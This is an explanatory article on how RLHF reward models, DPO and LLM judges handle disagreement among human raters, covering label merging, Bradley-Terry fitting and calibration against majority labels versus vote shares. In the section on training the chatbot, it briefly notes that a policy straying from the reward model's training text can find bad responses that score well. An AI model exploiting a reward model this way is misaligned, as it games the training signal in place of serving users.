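# Reward models and LLM judges when human raters disagree

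## How human comparisons become a training signal

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a chatbot's response and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers train it on human judgements, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

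A single number per response is a reasonable summary when people agree on which response is better, but many requests have no agreed best answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. They found two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes that the answers fall into just two groups, but an example needs only two good answers. Suppose ten raters read one metaphor of each kind, both well written, and six prefer the river while four prefer the weaver. If these ten are the whole population of raters, the river's vote share is 60%. A comparison like this one, where a substantial share of raters prefers each response, is called a contested comparison.

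### Collecting and merging labels

Developers gather judgements in several formats. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two other formats. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between two scores shows which response an annotator preferred. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses, picked a winner or called a tie, and marked their preference as slight or significant. Plain pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit statistical models of choice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

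When several people have judged the same pair, developers usually reduce their verdicts to one label. Zhang and colleagues report that majority vote is the standard method. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that in many prominent deployments developers do this deliberately and treat the remaining information as noise. The two metaphors then enter the dataset as "river beats weaver", the same label that a vote of ten to none would have produced.

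Some projects filter ratings as well as merging them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons, again with three to five annotators each, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most. If those three differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result to a whole number. They kept pairs that rounded to zero in the public release but did not use them to train the reward model.

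Suppose five annotators score the metaphors −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1. Only the three matching scores are kept, so a three-to-two split is recorded as a unanimous slight preference. If there are only three annotators and they give −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the pair is not used for training. If they give −2, −2 and 1, the pair is removed from the dataset entirely, on the grounds that the task was probably too subjective or annotators had missed something important.

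Rules like these remove both careless work and differences of taste, which raises measured agreement. The usual statistic here is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. HelpSteer3 reaches 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. Zhang and colleagues kept every annotation in the older HelpSteer2 and got 0.389. The two datasets also differ in rating format and prompts, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to filtering. The 0.89 measures agreement among the labels left after filtering, not how often people agree about chatbot answers.

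Other datasets have only one label per comparison, so there are no votes to merge. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that in reward modelling a response typically takes part in only one comparison. They contrast this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, which had played over 26,000 matches each on average. Over many contested pairs, single labels can preserve more information about how raters are split than majority votes do. Suppose a thousand prompts like the one about time all have the same 60–40 split, and one randomly drawn rater labels each. About 600 labels will favour the majority's kind of answer and 400 the minority's, and a model that treats the prompts as similar can learn the 60% rate. If the whole population voted on each prompt and only the majority choice were kept, all thousand labels would favour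 the majority's kind of answer.

### Fitting one score

Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a language model. They removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. The network receives the prompt and the response but not the rater's identity, because developers pool the annotators' data anonymously. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) begin their analysis in *Distributional Preference Learning* from this fact.

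Raters supply comparisons and the network outputs scores, so developers need a rule that links the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is familiar from the ranking of sports teams. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

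where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference counts: adding 5 to both scores changes nothing.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

which is close to zero when the winner's score is far ahead and large when it is behind. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring the average loss down over the whole dataset.

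For the metaphors, let d be the river's lead in score, and keep all ten votes. Six raters each contribute −ln σ(d) and four contribute −ln σ(−d). The average comes to 0.693 when d is 0, 0.673 when d is 0.405, and 0.927 when d is 2. The lowest point lies where σ(d) equals 0.6, and solving for d gives

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The score gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the river. A 51% vote share gives a gap of 0.04, and a 90% share gives a gap of 2.197.

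Replacing the ten votes with the single majority label removes the minimum from the loss. The loss is 0.511 at a gap of 0.405, 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice, the network's limits, the other comparisons and the length of training keep the gap finite, but nothing in this pair's label would lead the fit to 0.405.

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes a reason why raters differ. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, every response has one fixed value, which each rater perceives with a personal bias. The difference between a rater's biases towards two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Under this assumption, the four people who chose the weaver were responding to the same underlying quality as the other six, but their biases outweighed the river's higher value. That may be true, but the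 same score gap is also consistent with four people having a lasting dislike of river metaphors.

If a dataset contains ratings, the network can be trained to predict them directly by minimising the squared error. The best single prediction for a response is then its mean rating. A response with five ratings of 5 and five of 1 gets a score of 3, and so does a response that all ten raters scored 3.

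### Training the chatbot on the score

The last stage trains the chatbot itself. Researchers call it the policy, written π, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats for many thousands of prompts, and no human judges the individual responses.

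Developers do not maximise the score alone. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, state the standard objective in this form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy, E is the average over both, and π₀ is the model as it was before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The divergence is the logarithm of the probability that π gives a response minus the logarithm of the probability that π₀ gives it, averaged over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models are identical. The positive number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

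The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and a policy that strays far from such text can find bad responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty helps preserve variety in the answers. How often the policy still gives an answer that a minority prefers depends on the starting model and β as well as on the scores.

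Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, making the winner more probable relative to the loser. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and has the same penalised objective, so contested comparisons are still a problem.

An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to score a response or pick the better of two. Developers use these judges to compare finished chatbots and to supply rewards during training.

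### Where learned rewards remain in use

Much of the reinforcement learning behind current models relies on automatic checks rather than human taste. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes such rewards as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. No such check exists for whether a story is engaging. Wang and colleagues give creativity, pace and plot as examples of qualities that a program cannot easily verify, and the quality of a metaphor about time is another.

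For such tasks developers still use learned rewards, though the form is changing. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's account of one of its large models, describes several rounds of RLHF for chat. Its reward model is generative, meaning a language model that reasons about two candidate responses before scoring them. If developers supply several principles to judge by, it scores the responses on each principle and then overall, and only the overall scores are used to train the policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training without a conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers wrote rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and had the model being trained also serve as the judge, with a small set of human annotations to learn from. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that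 GLM-5's training used similar criteria, including expressiveness and creativity.

Neither change removes the difficulty with the two metaphors. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that in rubric training, an LLM judge assesses each criterion and the developers then combine the results into one number. The human data can also be the same. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports training a generative reward model partly on HelpSteer3, the dataset with the filtering rules described above. A more capable judge may well be better at spotting errors, but that doesn't determine whether it should rank the river above the weaver, or by how much.

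### Three steps at which disagreement can be lost

Disagreement among raters can be lost when developers merge the labels, when they fit a single score, and when they optimise the policy. Merging is the easiest of these steps to avoid, since a developer can keep every vote.

The effects of fitting are harder to avoid. A score gap of 0.405 preserves the 60% preference for this one pair but does not record who the four dissenters were. When there are many responses, the scores rank them by the Borda count, a voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on who was sampled, how the labels were modelled and which loss the developers chose.

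Xiao and colleagues show that optimisation can produce a policy that almost never gives the minority's answer, even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. A developer who estimates the reward gap of 0.405 exactly may therefore still end up with a chatbot that almost always answers "time is a river".

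## Why raters disagree

At least four different causes could produce a six-to-four vote for the river metaphor over the weaver. A developer would want to treat these causes differently, but can't tell from the count alone which ones apply.

Some ratings are errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's prompt. One rater gave it 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another. The 47 suggests that the rater had not read the reply carefully that time.

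Raters can disagree because a request is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed the program's command prompt and asked what came next. Both responses fit fair readings of the request, and a chatbot could ask the user which one they meant.

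Other disagreements come from stable differences in taste or values. When a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. A rater who prefers short answers will probably choose the shorter one today and next month, and reading more carefully won't change that.

Finally, people may form a preference only when someone asks for it. In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have had no settled view about which mattered more.

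### How often raters diverge, and over what

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. MultiPref's annotators had marked each preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, the researchers counted a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference. The rate of diverging pairs was 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

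Under this broad rule, a three-to-one vote counts as diverging even if only one of the four annotators felt strongly. Pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other are rarer, at 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

These rates can't establish the cause either. Suppose all annotators share the same taste, but each independently picks the wrong response 10% of the time. Four annotators would then split on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), and three annotators on 27%. Random mistakes alone would therefore produce rates close to the observed ones. Evidence of real differences in taste has to come from what people disagreed about.

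Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of them independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they would assign the same causes. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

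| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
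| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred for themselves why the annotators disagreed. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so it is easy to name these differences as the cause afterwards.

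In 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, a response contains errors that some annotators miss or consider minor. In one example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who preferred that response may not have known what the sieve does. Keeping every dissenting vote would also keep votes like this one.

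Better instructions and checks raise agreement, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from removing mistakes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. Kappa rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines (for instance, on how to rate an answer to an unclear prompt), kept only the three closest ratings, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. The clearer guidelines probably reduced confusion, but removing frequent dissenters could also exclude conscientious people with unusual tastes.

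*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a more direct way to find errors, which is to have annotators review the reasons behind labels. The task was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement was 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.50 after annotators withdrew any of their own labels they no longer endorsed, and to 0.69 after their peers also rejected some. The labels people withdrew themselves are good evidence of error, but peers could also reject a defensible minority reading. Inference has firmer standards than a choice between metaphors, so the effect may not be as large for preferences.

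### Whether the scores form separate peaks

Pairwise votes don't show how raters' opinions of a single response are distributed. An average rating of 3 can come from ten 3s or from an even split between 5s and 1s. The second distribution is multimodal, meaning it has separate peaks.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, looked for such peaks in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings. For helpfulness, 43.5% of examples had ratings at least two points apart, and 24.3% had both low and high ratings. They report separated clusters in 28.2%, presumably meaning ratings with an empty level between them, such as two 2s and a 4. By contrast, MultiPref's annotators were unanimous about harmlessness in 87.1% of examples. Wang, He and colleagues infer that clusters are more pronounced on subjective qualities and are not an artefact of the rating format.

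In HelpSteer2, 27.8% of examples have separated clusters of correctness ratings, almost the same share as for helpfulness. Correctness is seldom a matter of taste, so many of those clusters probably arise because some annotators noticed a mistake that others missed. The agreement on harmlessness may be less informative than it looks, since most everyday requests carry little risk of harm.

Three to five ratings per response may be too few to show whether people fall into distinct camps. HelpSteer2 collected three ratings per sample and added two more if the first three differed by over two points in helpfulness, for an average of 3.41. Suppose opinion about a response has a single peak, with 50% of people choosing the middle score, 20% choosing each score next to it and 5% choosing each extreme. The highest and lowest of three random ratings will then be at least two points apart 42% of the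 time, and 24% of the time the ratings will skip a score in between. The observed figures in HelpSteer2 were 43.5% and 28.2%. A population without camps could therefore produce nearly the same figures, though real camps may well exist there.

Small panels can also hide disagreement. If a population splits 60–40 over two responses, three random raters will all choose the same one 28% of the time, and five will do so 9% of the time. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) warns that with about five annotators per item, standard tests for two peaks in the ratings become unstable and cannot reliably detect them.

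One way around this is to look for a pattern across many prompts instead of testing each one. *TASTE* (2026), a study of designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics, uses majority cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. If raters share a weak common ranking and apply it noisily, cycles should be rarer than with random rankings. Rival factions, each with its own consistent ranking, should make cycles more common. Five raters per prompt are enough because the test pools evidence from the whole dataset, but it cannot identify which prompts divide people.

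The alternative is to collect more ratings of each item. *Artificial Hivemind* did this with 25 raters per item in its Infinity-Chat dataset. But more ratings may not reveal more peaks in their distribution. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) fits mixtures of bell curves to people's ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning. In one of its datasets, only a minority of items had two peaks, and the second peak was usually small. Similarity of meaning is less personal than the quality of a poem, so preferences could be more divided, but this has to be shown for each kind of judgement.

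### When several answers are acceptable

A comparison forces raters to choose even if they would be happy with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed that constraint in a study of 20 Malaysian participants. In their example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent can accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

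The study used 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, with three chatbot responses to each. For each prompt, three participants marked every response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept as many responses as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the participants. On those prompts, a developer who kept only the most accepted response would have discarded another that a majority also accepted.

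This is different from disagreement about which response is best. If all three participants accept responses A and B and reject C, they agree completely, yet the prompt counts towards the 79%. Conversely, ten people who like both metaphors about time can still split six to four when asked to pick one. The comparison then records a contested pair, but not that either answer would have satisfied everyone. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the opposing views cannot all hold.

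With three raters per prompt, though, a majority is easy to reach. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgement independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-accepted responses. The reported 79% therefore follows from participants' general readiness to accept responses, and is not evidence that particular cultural outlooks favoured particular answers. When Chua and colleagues required all three participants to accept a response, the share of prompts with two or more such responses fell to 21.5%. The same calculation gives 18%.

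Chua and colleagues considered whether people were accepting responses indiscriminately. They found no detectable relation between how many responses a participant accepted and how often that participant's choices matched the majority's, though with only 20 participants they could easily have missed one. They also quote coherent reasons for the discarded responses, such as a reading of a village proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. Those reasons are better evidence for their view than the 79% figure. The responses were meant to express agreement, disagreement and a balanced position, but on sensitive topics they sometimes converged on cautious wording, so people may have accepted two responses because they were much alike. The study shows that many raters are willing to accept more than one answer, but its numbers shouldn't be read as estimates for Malaysia as a whole.

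### The objection that some answers express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether even a careful rater always has a preference to report, as the argument so far has assumed. They point to survey research since the 1960s in which people answered political questions almost at random when asked again months later, and to psychological experiments in which changing the wording reversed people's choices. Raters have to enter a number even if they have never thought about the question, such as whether a chatbot should praise a celebrity.

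Ghafouri and colleagues studied how consistently individual raters score chatbot replies in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries. When the same rater scored near-identical exchanges, 20% of the pairs of scores differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and one rater scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was exactly the same. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot.

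Those two percentages cover only cases already selected for inconsistency, so they do not estimate how many ratings in PRISM are meaningless. The classification also depends heavily on the content of the exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues classify widely varying scores for a greeting as non-attitudes, because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, but they classify varying scores for a controversial topic as constructed preferences.

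Ratings look more consistent in the wider evidence. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of scores for prompts that meant the same thing in different words. The two scores were within 15 points in 70.8% of pairs and differed by more than 30 in 16.7%. They accept that many judgements, particularly between a clearly better and a clearly worse response, probably reflect stable preferences, and that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts can reasonably be said to have a weak preference for A.

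Ghafouri and colleagues argue that instability in ratings is not symmetrical, so it doesn't simply average out over many raters, as defenders of current practice could claim. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. These results show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the consistent raters were right, because someone who marks almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

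### Asking the same rater again

Repeating a question is the most direct way to separate lasting tastes from momentary ones. Suppose that a rater picks the river metaphor with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. The chance that two answers from this rater match is

p² + (1 − p)²

Two populations can both vote 60–40 for the river for different reasons. In one, 60% of people always choose the river and 40% always choose the weaver, so a person asked twice always gives the same answer. In the other, everyone chooses the river with probability p = 0.6, so a person asked twice gives the same answer only 52% of the time. A single round of voting cannot distinguish the two populations, and the Bradley-Terry model assigns both the same score gap of 0.405. But personalizing answers would help only in the first population, where a chatbot could give each person the metaphor they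 prefer.

*Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review, found that studies of language data rarely report whether raters agree with themselves over time. In a small test described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

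If raters of the two metaphors matched their own earlier answers 68% of the time, that rate would be a third of the way from 52% to 100%. Under the simple model above, lasting differences between people would then account for about a third of the variation in votes, and fluctuation within each person would account for the rest. Ten participants are far too few to establish the typical rate, but the result makes it risky to treat every dissenting vote as a sign of a separate group with different preferences, especially when the rater marked the preference as slight.

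In a larger study of moral choices, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. Six of the comparisons were repeated twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled so that participants would not recognise the repeats. On average, participants changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many competing considerations.

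Not all of this variation was random. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, while others fluctuated without a clear direction. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention. Two differing answers aren't enough to tell which kind of change occurred, but a longer series can help, since a considered change of mind should persist.

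Raters who answer consistently may still disagree because they interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. The two would appear to have opposing tastes even if they would agree once someone had defined the word. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding. Researchers would also need to ask raters how they interpreted the word.

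## What calibration means when raters disagree

A score gap of 0.405 between the river and weaver metaphors corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers the river. Whether 60% is a good prediction depends on what the developer compares it with.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Most later work on neural networks uses the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier picks an answer and attaches a confidence p to it. It is perfectly calibrated if

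P(the pick is correct, given that the confidence is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Out of 100 picks with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A reward model picks the response with the higher score, and its confidence is the logistic function of the score gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score is not a probability, because only the gap between two scores affects the predicted preference.

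Few predictions in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as all those between 0.55 and 0.60. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average mismatch across bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Guo and colleagues typically found an ECE of 4% to 10% in image and text classifiers. To correct this, they recommend temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one number, T, fitted on separate data. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.

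This definition assumes that every question has a correct answer, as labeling a photograph of a cat does. There may be no correct answer when raters choose between two good metaphors.

### One set of votes, two verdicts

Suppose raters split 60–40 on each of 100 pairs. Model A always gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.60, and model B always gives it 0.99. Each model's predictions all fall into one bin, so computing its ECE takes a single subtraction.

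| What counts as correct | Accuracy of both models | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the majority label | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Matching an individual vote | 0.60 | 0 | 0.39 |

Against majority labels, A looks badly underconfident and B looks almost perfect. Against individual votes, A is perfect and B is badly overconfident.

The same reversal appears under the Brier score, which uses no bins, so the binning in ECE does not cause it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and lower is better. Against majority labels, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.0001. Against individual votes, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.39. On these votes, 0.24 is the lowest score any constant prediction can get, and only 0.60 gets it. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that, on average, the true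 probability gets the best score and every other prediction does worse.

The same reversal occurs with real votes. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one version of a language model on the majority labels and another on the full vote shares from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy. The version trained on majority labels had the lower ECE when measured against those labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but the higher calibration error when measured against the vote shares (0.090 versus 0.031).

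Calibrating a model to majority labels can make it look better calibrated while worsening its calibration to individual labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which annotators agreed about two clusters of examples and split 70–30 over a third cluster. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased it against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

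### Four targets

The majority label is a sensible target when a question has a right answer that some raters miss. If eight of ten people correctly notice a bug in a program, the other two are mistaken, and a good reward model should be close to certain. The majority label also suits a developer who only wants to predict which response would win a vote. For the two metaphors, however, this target would make the model certain of a preference that only a modest majority of raters share.

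The vote share is a better target for finding contested comparisons, for instance to decide when a chatbot should offer two answers or ask what the user wants. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a chosen population prefers a given response. Calibration depends on that population and on which comparisons are used to measure it. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) explains that calibration on one mix of comparisons does not guarantee calibration on another. For example, an LLM judge that is calibrated on everyday requests could be badly off on requests a developer selected for their difficulty.

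A collection of reward functions can also represent a vote share. It is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of functions that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. Six functions that score the river higher and four that score the weaver higher would match the 60–40 vote.

Some decisions require the full distribution of ratings. A vote share does not record how strongly people feel, and an average rating can hide a split among raters. A developer who wants to avoid answers that a minority would hate needs to predict the lowest ratings as well as the average.

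Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, distinguish weak calibration from strong calibration, which is more demanding. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for sun, rain and snow. Weak calibration means that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain, and likewise for sun and snow. Strong calibration means that, among days with the same complete forecast, all three frequencies match the forecast. A forecaster can be weakly but not strongly calibrated when errors cancel out. For example, rain might fall on 20% of days with one complete forecast and 40% of days with another, although both gave it a 30% chance. A reward model could similarly predict the right share of 5s overall while overestimating it for long answers and underestimating it for short ones.

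The last target, one person's own choice, is the right one for a personalised chatbot. A developer can estimate it only with information about that person, and preferably with repeated answers to the same comparison, since people don't always choose the same response twice.

### Right for a population, wrong for its members

A prediction can match the vote share exactly and still be wrong for every individual. In the population where 60% of people always choose the river and 40% always choose the weaver, 0.60 is the right probability that a randomly drawn person will choose the river. For any particular person, the right probability is 1 or 0, so the prediction is 0.40 too low for those who choose the river and 0.60 too high for those who choose the weaver. *PEBS* (2026) similarly argues that reward models fitted to pooled ratings fit an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator.

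If everyone instead chose the river 60% of the time, the same prediction would be right for each person. In both cases, the prediction would be perfectly calibrated on a test against votes from randomly drawn people, so passing that test is no evidence that a chatbot can adapt to its user.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Reports on reward models more often give measures other than calibration. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the reference label favours. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of items matches people's, from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Researchers can use it to test whether a model separates pairs that raters disagree on from pairs they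 agree on.

Accuracy, rank correlation and AUROC don't change when the score gaps change size but keep the same order. If a developer doubles every score, the river's lead rises from 0.405 to 0.811 and its predicted probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69. A probability of 0.90 becomes 0.99. The same response still wins each pair and every ranking stays the same, but a model that matched the vote shares before is now overconfident. Doubling the scores is temperature scaling with T = 0.5, and Guo and colleagues note that temperature scaling never changes which answer a classifier picks.

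A model can also be calibrated without predicting which response raters prefer. Suppose raters favour the first response 90–10 on half the pairs and the second response 90–10 on the other half. A model that gives every first response a probability of 0.50 is calibrated against the votes, but its predictions don't distinguish the two halves. It lacks resolution, which is the extent to which pairs with different predictions have different vote shares.

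Kohli measured calibration and resolution separately. Label smoothing, one of the training methods, moves a fixed part of every label away from the majority's answer, whether or not people disagreed about that item. It reduced the calibration part of the error from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, which went from 0.160 to 0.161. With training on vote shares, the calibration part was 0.005 and resolution was 0.171. The model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with people's actual disagreement after training on vote shares (0.64) than after smoothing of any strength (0.45 to 0.49). Lowering confidence on every item can correct a model's average confidence, but it does not teach the model which items people disagree about.

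### The case against measuring calibration on majority labels

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that the usual test fails whenever several labels are reasonable. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. On some items, people inherently disagree, so the right description of the item is a distribution of labels and not a single label.
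2. A classifier that predicts this distribution exactly should count as perfectly calibrated.
3. Researchers usually decide whether a prediction is correct by comparing it with the majority label.
4. The exact classifier's top pick always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree.
5. Its ECE is therefore above zero, and it could reach zero only by misrepresenting how people vote.

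Model A, with its ECE of 0.40, is such a classifier. Baan and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items. A classifier that output each item's shares of the 100 votes as its probabilities had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the task, had an ECE of 0.14, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.03. The effect would be smaller in a typical dataset, because ChaosNLI consists of items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

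Baan and colleagues propose comparing each prediction with the votes on the same item. Their main measure is the total variation distance, which for two responses is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the vote share. On this measure, temperature scaling helped RoBERTa much less, reducing the average distance from 0.26 to 0.22. It made the worst predictions less extreme, but fewer predictions matched the votes closely.

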